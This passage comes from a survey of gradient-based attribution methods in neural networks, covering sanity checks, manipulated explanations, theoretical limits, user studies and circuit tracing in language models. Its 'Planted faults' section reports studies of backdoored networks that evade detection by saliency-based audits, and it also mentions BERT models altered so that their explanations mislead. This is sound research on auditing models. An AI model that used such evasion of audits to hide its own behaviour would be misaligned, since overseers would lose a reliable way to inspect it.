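In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2023), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop LRP, object to using the randomisation test to rank methods. They began by noting that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did badly on this test, but clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred patches of an image in order of the patches' scores.

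One cause is that noise does well on the test. For patches A and B from two maps, SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to zero. The test counts this low similarity as a success, so a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would get an excellent result. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which improves their scores for a reason unrelated to what the network learned.

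Another cause is that randomising the top of a network leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, nothing above them can respond to it either, so its score should stay at zero. Strongly active neurons also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, if random weights give the stronger group a positive total contribution, the weaker group's contribution exceeds it only about 3% of the time.

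Many networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in ResNet-34, the class logits stayed strongly correlated with their original values, because much of the signal went around that layer. A good attribution map should therefore stay similar.

Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the model's behaviour changes. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, because a larger change does not mean a better method. They explain why good maps can remain partly similar after randomisation, but not why the z⁺-rule gives the same map for a cat and a dog.

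The result also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, with and without SmoothGrad, on three networks that locate objects in photographs, and rated how much the maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, but both forms of guided backpropagation scored 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation gives the same result as the plain gradient on that network. The ratings were subjective and based on 15 images, but they show that a method that passes on one architecture may not pass on another.

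### One function added to every logit

A map that passes the randomisation test depends on the weights, but it may not show how the network tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) demonstrate this with a short calculation in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*.

Section 3 noted that adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The same is true if the added amount is a function of the input, g(x):

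exp(fᵢ(x) + g(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x) + g(x)) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x))

The factor exp(g(x)) appears in every term and cancels. But the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x), and g can be any differentiable function.

Take a classifier with two classes and two inputs:

f_cat = 2x₁
f_dog = x₂

At (1, 1) the logits are 2 and 1, and the probability of "cat" is 0.73. The gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0), so only x₁ seems to matter. Adding g = −2x₁ + 50x₂ to both logits changes them to 50 and 49 at (1, 1), but leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged at every input. The gradient of the cat logit is now (0, 50), so only x₂ seems to matter.

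Integrated gradients has the same problem when it explains a single logit. Its baseline cancels a constant (section 4), but the scores still include a share of g(x) − g(x′). Implementation invariance does not help, because the two networks compute different logits even though their probabilities are the same.

Using the difference between the logits avoids the problem. This difference is 2x₁ − x₂ for both classifiers, and its gradient, (2, −1), correctly shows that raising x₂ counts against "cat". The gradient of the log-probability is also the same for both, but it shrinks towards zero as the classifier becomes certain. Srinivas and Fleuret add that even the gradient of the loss is fragile. Adding a ripple of ε·sin(mx) changes the loss by at most ε, but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 100,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but the slope can change by 100.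 The ripple requires a very uneven function, whereas the logit shift works with a smooth one and leaves the predictions exactly the same.

### Why real gradients look structured

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not directly determine g. The gradients of ordinary classifiers could therefore be arbitrary, but they often outline objects. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. If exp(fᵢ(x)) is proportional to how common image x is among images of class i, then the gradient of fᵢ points towards changes that make x more typical of that class.

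To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs. They trained one version with score matching, which fits the gradients to the distribution of the images, another with a term that has the opposite effect, and a third with a penalty on large gradients. They then changed random inputs step by step to raise the logit of a class, and measured how often a separate classifier recognised the resulting images as that class.

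| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Score matching | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Opposite of score matching | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The gradient maps followed the same broad pattern. They were clearest in the networks trained with score matching or the penalty, and noisiest in the network trained against score matching. When Srinivas and Fleuret replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest, the clearer maps were also better at identifying pixels that the network did not need.

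They then used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to replace in the images given to the ordinary network. The gradients from score matching and from the penalty worked better than the ordinary network's own. This suggests that gradients can do well on a deletion test by highlighting the parts of an image that matter for the task in general, rather than by describing the particular network being tested.

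These results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't prove it. The penalty produced the most recognisable images without training the network to model the data, so part of the improvement may come from smoother functions. The ordinary network also scored noisy images as more typical than real ones, so any match with the true distribution is incomplete. Srinivas and Fleuret leave open why ordinary training would produce a match. They advise against explaining classifiers with the gradients of single logits.

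### A constant added to every input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed the encoding of the input instead. They added a fixed list of numbers m to every image and adjusted the biases in the first layer to compensate:

b₂ = b₁ − w·m

Every neuron then has the same value as before, so the two networks have the same weights, predictions and gradients. Kindermans and colleagues argue that an explanation should stay the same too, a property they call input invariance.

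For example, let f = 5a + 5b, where a and b are pixels, black is 0 and white is 1. If a is white and b is black, f = 5 and gradient times input gives (5, 0). Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes white 0 and black −1. The network adjusted for this shift, f = 5a + 5b + 10, still outputs 5, but the scores are now (0, −5). The nonzero score has moved from the white pixel to the black one, although only the numbers representing the colours have changed.

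Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a classifier of handwritten digits. Gradients and guided backpropagation were unaffected, but gradient times input and LRP changed. Integrated gradients changed with a baseline of zero and stayed the same with a black image as the baseline. Guided backpropagation failed the randomisation test but passes this one because it uses the weights and the pattern of active neurons, which the shift does not change.

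A black baseline does not protect integrated gradients against every shift. When the added constant m was a picture of a checkered box, the box appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline tested, because a uniform image no longer represented black in the new encoding. PatternAttribution was unaffected because it uses covariances, which do not change when a constant is added.

For integrated gradients, the problem comes from keeping the same baseline values after their meaning has changed. If x′ also becomes x′ + m, the distance from the baseline and the slopes along the path stay the same, so the scores do too. Anyone who reports a "zero baseline" therefore has to state what zero represents in the data.

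### Changed maps, unchanged predictions

Other researchers have changed maps deliberately. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues each found that two nearly identical images can have very different explanations, even when the network classifies them the same way. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), Wang, Tuyls and colleagues altered BERT models so that gradient maps highlighted irrelevant words while the predictions stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients was the most resilient of the three saliency methods they tested.

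Section 5 mentioned the reply that such attacks are very unlike ordinary use. Another reply, from Freiesleben and König's *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), is that the methods "do nothing wrong", because a simple explanation cannot be faithful to every aspect of a complex model. A method describes one aspect, which someone can change while leaving most of the model's behaviour unchanged. Freiesleben and König doubt that anyone could fool every technique at once, so they recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

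This is right about the gradient as a measure of sensitivity. If someone alters a network so that its slopes are large for irrelevant words, a map that shows those large slopes is accurate. But it would be a mistake to infer that the network based its prediction on those words. Freiesleben and König accept that the attacks matter because they show how hard the explanations are to interpret. The risk of this mistake is greatest in an audit, where the company that supplies the model may benefit from a misleading map.

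### Repeats on newer models

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 have repeated the randomisation test, mostly to check a new method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to an image transformer that produces its own maps. The correlations between the maps before and after randomisation were below 0.5, so the maps depended on the weights.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026), also about a vision transformer, shows that the result can depend on how similarity is measured. After full randomisation, integrated gradients changed the most, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 to the original maps. The model's built-in maps kept only 11% of their top-ranked patches, close to the 10% expected by chance, although their cosine similarity of 0.96 would suggest that they barely changed and so failed the test. Smooth maps without negative scores tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they rank patches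 differently.

*GeoXplain* (2026) randomised progressively more of Aurora, a large weather forecasting model. The maps from every method became weaker and less like the originals, and they collapsed completely once randomisation reached the input layers. This shows that the scores depend on the weights. However, a random network may respond very little to its input, so the collapse is weak evidence that the patterns in the original maps are right. *GeoXplain* treats the test as necessary but not sufficient.

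The problem with altered backward rules has also reappeared, though on an older network, VGG-16. When *Hidden Monotonicity* randomised the network's last three layers, SplitLRP (its version of LRP for a network split into two streams) gave almost the same maps as before, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The criticism of the test has also affected practice. *Playing the Network Backward* leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results.

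These repeats concern images and weather, so they do not show how well the methods would work on current language models. The logit-shift result follows from the softmax formula, which language models also use, so it applies to a map for the logit of "Rome" as well as to one for "cat", without needing a repeat.

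## Whether the scores let a reader predict the model

A score can depend on what a network has learned without helping anyone predict what the network will do. Sceptics argue that a score means something only if it supports a stated inference. Someone who says that income mattered to a loan decision should be able to say what that implies, such as that the model's output would rise if the applicant earned more.

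People already draw such inferences. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of clinical trials that used SHAP to find which eligibility rules matter. The researchers took a score near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on a measure of patient survival.

### Scores as evidence

Bilodeau and colleagues treat this kind of inference as a hypothesis test. A reader sees the scores for one input and must choose between two descriptions of the model near that input, such as "the output rises when this feature rises" and "the output falls". The reader may use any decision rule based only on the scores and, optionally, a coin toss. Let A be the rule's lowest probability of a right answer among all models whose output rises, and B the lowest among all models whose output falls.

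Tossing a coin gives A = B = 1/2. Always answering "rises" gives A = 1 and B = 0. Both rules ignore the model, and both have A + B = 1, so a rule that learns anything from the scores needs a higher total. The theorem states that for every attribution method that is both complete and linear,

A + B ≤ 1

Integrated gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function. The theorem also assumes a class of models rich enough to take the shapes in question near the input and change shape elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. At least part of the baseline must also lie outside the range of changes the reader is asking about.

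A model with one feature illustrates the idea of the proof. Any method that satisfies completeness must give that feature a score of f(x) − f(x′). The table compares three models at x = 2, using a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Slope at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Q: x − 2ReLU(x − 1.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| R: x/2 + 3ReLU(1 − x) | 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 |

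P and Q have the same score, but increasing x from 2 raises P's output and lowers Q's. P and R are identical for every x above 1, yet their scores have opposite signs. The general proof likewise starts with any behaviour near the input, then changes the function farther away so that the score relative to the baseline takes any desired value. With many features, the proof uses a model that depends on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

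All three scores are correct as contributions. The theorem concerns readers who use them to predict what happens near the input.

It is also a worst-case result, because A and B are the lowest probabilities over a whole class of models. To show that the problem is not confined to contrived cases, Bilodeau and colleagues examined the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that at x = 1 the score and the slope have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models, provided that the average of Xⁿ over the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. That condition is not sufficient by itself, though the result does hold if the baseline values also average zero. With n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.8, the signs disagree for only about 2% of models, because a baseline that close to the input makes the score a good guide to the slope.

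### Trained networks and direct queries

Ordinary training might produce better-behaved networks than the proof allows for. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets (such as credit applications) and three datasets of small images. For 20 test inputs per network, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the network's actual outputs. They then tested whether the scores could predict if raising the feature gave a higher output than lowering it, and if the output was unusually responsive to the feature.

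SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks learn simpler functions from tabular data, so the gradient stays accurate farther from the input. The image results are weak evidence about how people use saliency maps, because the test sampled ten single pixels and a viewer looks at whole regions.

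In theory, if the changes to a feature are small enough, the size of the plain gradient separates models that respond clearly to the feature from models that barely respond. Complete and linear methods cannot do this however small the changes are, because a distant baseline still affects their scores. But a single limit on the size of the change can work for a whole class of models only if their curvature is also limited. The function Kx², for example, has a slope of 0 at x = 0 for every K, but a large enough K makes the output change a lot within any fixed distance.

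Someone with a specific question can measure the answer instead. Suppose that the output changes by at most L per unit of a feature, and that the reader wants to know whether moving the feature by up to δ ever changes the output by ε. A response that peaks at ε well inside that range must be non-zero over a stretch at least 2ε/L long. If the reader runs the model at n random points in the range, the probability of hitting that stretch is at least

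1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten runs find the response 89% of the time and never report a false one. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of models whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%. A whole photograph would take far too many runs, so direct queries suit a reader who already suspects that a few particular features matter.

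### Advice on changing the outcome

A person whose loan application was rejected may want to know what to change. Researchers call this recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023) ask whether scores can provide this advice. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores point towards a good enough outcome whenever the person can reach one by changing the input by at most δ. They call a method robust if its scores vary continuously with the input, so that people with nearly identical applications get similar advice.

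Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties. They explain the proof with f(x) = x², where a person wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can change x by at most 2.

1. Moving left by 2 changes the output by 4 − 4x, which is enough if x is at most 0.75.
2. Moving right by 2 changes it by 4 + 4x, which is enough if x is at least −0.75.
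3. Below −0.75 only a move to the left works, so the score must be negative. Above 0.75 it must be positive.
4. A continuous score therefore passes through zero somewhere between −0.75 and 0.75. But a score of zero gives no direction, and everyone in that range could have succeeded by moving either way.

Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both give 2x here, which fails at x = 0. Integrated gradients can point the wrong way. For f(x) = exp(−x²) with a baseline of 0, the score is negative everywhere except at x = 0. Someone at x = 2 who wants to lower the output and reads the negative sign as a direction would move left, which raises the output.

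A more practical example is a website that rejects profile pictures if the person and the background are too similar in brightness. When the two have the same average brightness, the gradient is zero at every pixel and the saliency map is blank. Making the background darker or lighter would fix the picture, but the map shows neither option.

Fokkema and colleagues' theorem covers every attribution method, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' covers only complete and linear ones. But Fokkema and colleagues' theorem guarantees a failure only at some inputs of some models. A method can still achieve either useful advice or robustness alone. A counterfactual explanation, which finds the nearest input with an acceptable outcome, always gives valid advice when any exists, but that advice can change abruptly between two similar people. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, since useful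 advice is the purpose of recourse. They also suggest listing several directions, so that a single score doesn't have to switch between them.

### Slopes that real data never exercise

A prediction about a model also depends on which inputs the reader has in mind. Real data may never contain the one-feature changes that gradients describe (section 2). *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) shows the consequence using two forecasting models that behave identically on all real data.

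Let x₁ and x₂ be two successive readings, and suppose that the second is always exactly twice the first. The models are

f = x₂
g = x₂ + 3(x₂ − 2x₁)

The expression in brackets is zero for every real pair of readings, so the two models always make the same forecast on real data. At (1, 2), for example, both output 2, but the gradient of f is (0, 1) and the gradient of g is (−6, 4). The first reading therefore appears to have no influence in f and a strong negative influence in g. The data don't determine which model training will produce, because the 3 could be any other number without changing any of these forecasts.

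Integrated gradients has the same problem. With a baseline of (0, 0), it gives (0, 2) for f and (−6, 8) for g. Every point on this path satisfies x₂ = 2x₁, so the unrealistic inputs discussed in Section 4 don't explain the difference. The scores differ because each slope describes a change to only one reading, which breaks the pattern in the data. If both readings change together, from (1, 2) to (2, 4), each model's output rises by 2.

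In the paper's test of this kind, plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and a time-series version of integrated gradients all scored the first reading 0.20 or 0.25 in the model that corresponds to g. The paper counts these scores as errors because it requires two models that agree on all real data to get the same attribution.

A defender of gradients can reply that g does have this sensitivity. If a faulty sensor reports 1.1 instead of 1 for the first reading, the output of g falls from 2 to 1.4, while the output of f stays at 2. An engineer who wants to know how the system will handle the fault needs the slope of −6, but that slope would mislead someone who wants to know how the forecast varies in normal operation.

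The paper's alternative also requires a score of zero for any input that adds no information once the others are known. In this example x₁ and x₂ each determine the other, so both must score zero. The scores then fail to account for a forecast that plainly varies with the readings.

### Planted faults

Researchers have tested whether attribution maps are useful in practice by training networks with known faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in a training set against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained network could tell empty skies from empty forests with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds. The attribution maps correctly put weight on the background.

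The maps were less useful when the fault was mislabeled training data. When the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label, the maps for those images looked much like the maps from a network trained with the right labels. Their scores on SSIM, the patch-by-patch comparison from section 7, were between 0.73 and 0.99.

A map that marks a shortcut is useful only if maps of networks that don't use the shortcut leave it unmarked. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained one network to rely on a hospital tag by adding the tag to the training images of one class, and trained another network that ignored it. They then showed both networks images with the tag. The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM)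 between the resulting maps and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

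The tag shows up in the maps whether or not the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it. A tag has sharp edges, and maps can trace edges regardless of what a network has learned (section 7). The methods also worked poorly for a blurred background, which has no outline to highlight, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

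The 2022 study also compared the two networks' maps on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. But the figures are hard to interpret because the maps of two sound networks could also differ this much.

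Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, dealt with that problem by training 12 normal networks that differed only in their random starting point. They scored a suspect network by

(average distance from its maps to the normal maps) / (average distance between the normal maps)

and counted it as detected if its score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than that of every normal network. Of their 24 abnormal networks, ten had obvious abnormalities, which usually lowered their accuracy on ordinary photographs. The maps detected nearly all of these, but a simple accuracy test would have caught most of them too. The other 14 had subtler faults. Some had a backdoor, meaning that a small planted pattern made them misclassify an image. Others had trained on photographs stamped with the number of the correct class, on data with one class missing, or on photographs with blurred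 faces.

| Method | Backdoor (6 networks) | Stamped number (4) | Missing class (3) | Blurred faces (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map. No method detected the missing classes or the blurred faces, and none reliably detected both of the other faults.

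The results were much better when the images included ones that triggered the fault. For the backdoored networks, all four methods produced a more abnormal map for an image with the planted pattern than for an ordinary image in 94% to 100% of comparisons. With only ordinary photographs, on which the backdoor has no effect, integrated gradients caught just one of these six networks. An auditor would therefore need a triggering image. They would also need a set of normal networks for comparison, which few people outside a laboratory have.

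Denain and Steinhardt also discuss a later benchmark of backdoored networks by Casper and colleagues. Most attribution methods roughly located the planted pattern but did not beat the baseline, a blank map. This comparison is severe because the benchmark penalised every highlight outside the pattern, so a map could fail it and still show a person where the pattern is.

### Studies with people

A map that marks the right pixels may still not help someone make a decision. In the 2020 study, 54 people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, the classifier's predictions and one kind of map, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

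For a normal classifier, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a classifier that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected, so the gradient and SmoothGrad maps seem to have helped, although some people still recommended the faulty classifier. For classifiers trained on wrong labels, the medians were 1, 2 and 1, but participants based those ratings mostly on the wrong predictions, not the maps. Adebayo and colleagues note that people who cannot recognise wrong answers might rely on maps more.

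The 2022 study recruited 200 people and told only one group that the classifier might depend on a shortcut. It compared SmoothGrad with predictions shown alone and with TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names.

| Shown to participants | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
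| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

These are again median ratings out of 5. SmoothGrad made unwarned participants a little more cautious about the faulty model, but their median rating of 3 was not a rejection. Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that a map can confirm a visible shortcut the user already suspects, if the user examines an image that contains the shortcut and asks about the right class.

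*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic part of this conclusion. It proposes a way to compare different kinds of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. In practice, the choice of images may matter as much as the choice of method, because an engineer with a million images has to decide which maps to look at. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) points out that experiments which show people only faulty cases assume that someone has already found those cases.

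Adebayo and colleagues describe two other studies that asked people to predict a model directly. Alqaraawi and colleagues found in 2020 that maps from layer-wise relevance propagation improved participants' understanding of an image classifier, but helped them only a little to predict its output for new images. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that attribution maps helped people no more than seeing the most similar training images.

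Critics of saliency research argue that such results reflect a more basic limit. A map describes what matters in an input the user already has, so it helps little with inputs unlike any in the test set. For inputs in the test set, the user could look for patterns in the model's successes and failures without maps. The participants who judged classifiers by their wrong predictions did roughly this.

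Maps have helped with a narrower task. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues gave people scores for the words in a text to help them find small edits that would fool a language classifier. People could use the scores to choose which words to change, then check each edit by running the classifier. The method took a lot of human effort and found only failures close to the starting text, but the scores did help people learn something new about the model. The method also suits gradients, which measure the effect of small changes, because people test each small edit as they make it.

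### Larger vision models

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested whether better classifiers produce better maps, which might be expected because they should rely more on the relevant parts of an image. They used 11 image models, five explanation methods and three datasets: chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, chest X-rays showing collapsed lungs, and photographs of pets. People had outlined the infection, the collapsed area or the animal, and a map scored well if its strongest pixels fell inside the outline.

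The largest model had the best maps in 11 of 90 comparisons between smaller and larger models of the same family. In another 31, the differences were statistically significant, but a smaller model did as well as the largest or better. The remaining 48 showed no significant difference. Most of the differences were small.

The scores were low throughout. For collapsed lungs, between 1% and 3% of a map's strongest pixels fell inside the outline. The outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average, so pixels chosen at random would score about as well as many of the maps. Yet most of these models classified the X-rays fairly accurately.

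Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may be using evidence outside the outlines and that such small targets make the test harsh. As in the 2013 contest for locating objects, a low score may reflect the model rather than the map. The scores also measure how well the maps agree with human outlines, not whether anyone could use them to predict the model. The largest model had only 303 million parameters, so the results do not extend to today's largest systems.

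## Whether gradients inside the model show how it works

Researchers can study what happens between a model's input and output by applying the calculations used for input attribution to the model's components. They look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. A circuit is easier to check than a saliency map because a researcher can disable the rest of the model and see whether the behaviour remains.

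### From scores to a circuit

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a behaviour and a number that measures it, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" after "The parents".
2. Score each component by multiplying the change in its activation between two prompts by the slope of that number, as in attribution patching, and average the scores over many pairs of prompts.
3. Keep the components with the highest scores.
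4. Replace the activations of all the others, often with their averages over a dataset, and measure the behaviour again.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, judge the result by two ratios. Let m(M) be the measurement for the full model, m(C) with only the circuit intact, m(rest) with only the circuit disabled, and m(∅) with every component disabled. Then

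faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))
completeness = (m(rest) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. This completeness is unrelated to the property of attribution scores adding up to the output. If the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3.6 for the circuit alone, 0.4 for the rest of the model and 0 with everything disabled, then faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

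Both ratios are necessary because a model can have redundant components. Suppose that components A and B can each produce the behaviour alone. A circuit containing only A has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1, because B still produces the behaviour when A is disabled. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the disabled components were suppressing the answer.

### Scoring connections

A list of components does not show which ones pass information to each other. In a transformer, they do so through the residual stream, so one component's output forms part of a later one's input. Edge attribution patching (EAP), the method of Syed and colleagues from section 6, scores the connection from component u to component v as

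(change in u's output) · (slope of the measured number with respect to v's input)

One backward pass gives the slopes for every v. Compared with real patching, this saves even more computation for connections than for single components, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components.

EAP-IG, the integrated-gradients version, averages the slopes over several points between the two prompts. One variant moves the embeddings of the whole prompt, so every component changes along the way. Another moves only the activation of the component it is scoring. Arora and colleagues point out a flaw in the first variant, which multiplies the average slope by the component's total change even though the component may not change at a steady rate.

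For example, suppose a component computes y = x², the output is y², and x goes from 0 to 1. Both y and the output rise by 1. The slope of the output with respect to y is 2y, or 2x², which averages 2/3 over the path, so the score is 2/3 instead of 1. Multiplying the slope at each step by the change in y during that step, then adding the results, gives the correct total. This method, called conductance, dates from 2018, but Arora and colleagues note that recent benchmarks do not use it.

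### RelP and the shared benchmark

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the slope with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. For transformers, the backward pass that computes this coefficient holds attention weights and normalisation fixed and halves the slopes at products (section 3).

Holding normalisation fixed can help when a patch makes a large change. Suppose a layer divides the model's state by its length, and a patch replaces the state (3, 0) with (0, 3). The first output falls from 1 to 0, but the gradient predicts no change because that output's slope at (3, 0) is zero in both directions. If the backward pass holds the length at 3, the slope along the first coordinate is 1/3, which correctly predicts a change of −1. The estimates are exact for both outputs only because the two states have the same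 length. If the patch were (0, 6), the second output would rise from 0 to 1, but the estimate would be 2.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts for indirect object identification (IOI), using eight models with up to 7 billion parameters. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.006 with the patching results, while RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956. RelP's advantage was smaller for attention outputs, which fits Nanda's finding that plain gradients already work well there. A few very bad estimates can greatly lower a correlation, so the 0.006 does not mean that every gradient estimate was bad.

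RelP has less of an advantage on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which tests methods on the same models and tasks. MIB measures how far faithfulness is from 1 for circuits of every size, from none of the model's connections to all of them, then averages these distances, so a perfect score is 0. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. The methods score connections unless otherwise noted.

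| Method | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | Science, easy | Science, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Gradient, scoring components | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| EAP, patching in average values | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, moving embeddings | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
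| EAP-IG, moving activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Arora and colleagues, who ran the RelP test, call RelP the best method on the benchmark, but they reported the best of several versions of it, and on average it only ties with EAP, which uses plain gradients. Other choices made more difference. Scoring connections instead of whole components reduced the error from 0.45 to 0.08. Using values from the paired prompt instead of average values when estimating effects reduced it from 0.15 to 0.08.

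### Two hundred neurons

MIB's components are attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits made of smaller components, single neurons, in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. For instance, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has", and the paired prompt changes "secretaries" to "secretary". They used four sentence patterns, with 300 pairs of prompts to find each circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

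The size of the circuits depended heavily on the definition of a neuron. A feed-forward layer computes its neurons' activations, then multiplies them by a matrix to produce its output. Earlier circuit research had treated the individual numbers in that output as neurons. Using the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages distinct roles for single neurons during training. Nothing in the architecture has this effect on the individual numbers in the output.

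One study compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few learned features. With integrated gradients, which took ten backward passes, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than feature circuits. RelP removed most of this difference with one backward pass. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, in a model with about 459,000 neurons at each token position.

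Those 200 neurons are only part of the mechanism. The test disables only other feed-forward neurons, so the attention layers still carry information about the subject to the verb. There are also far too many connections for anyone to read. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, instead changed the model's components so that the effects between them would be exactly linear (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025).

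They began by training a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the feed-forward layers using learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. For a particular prompt, they then built a local replacement model:

1. Put the transcoder's features in place of the feed-forward neurons.
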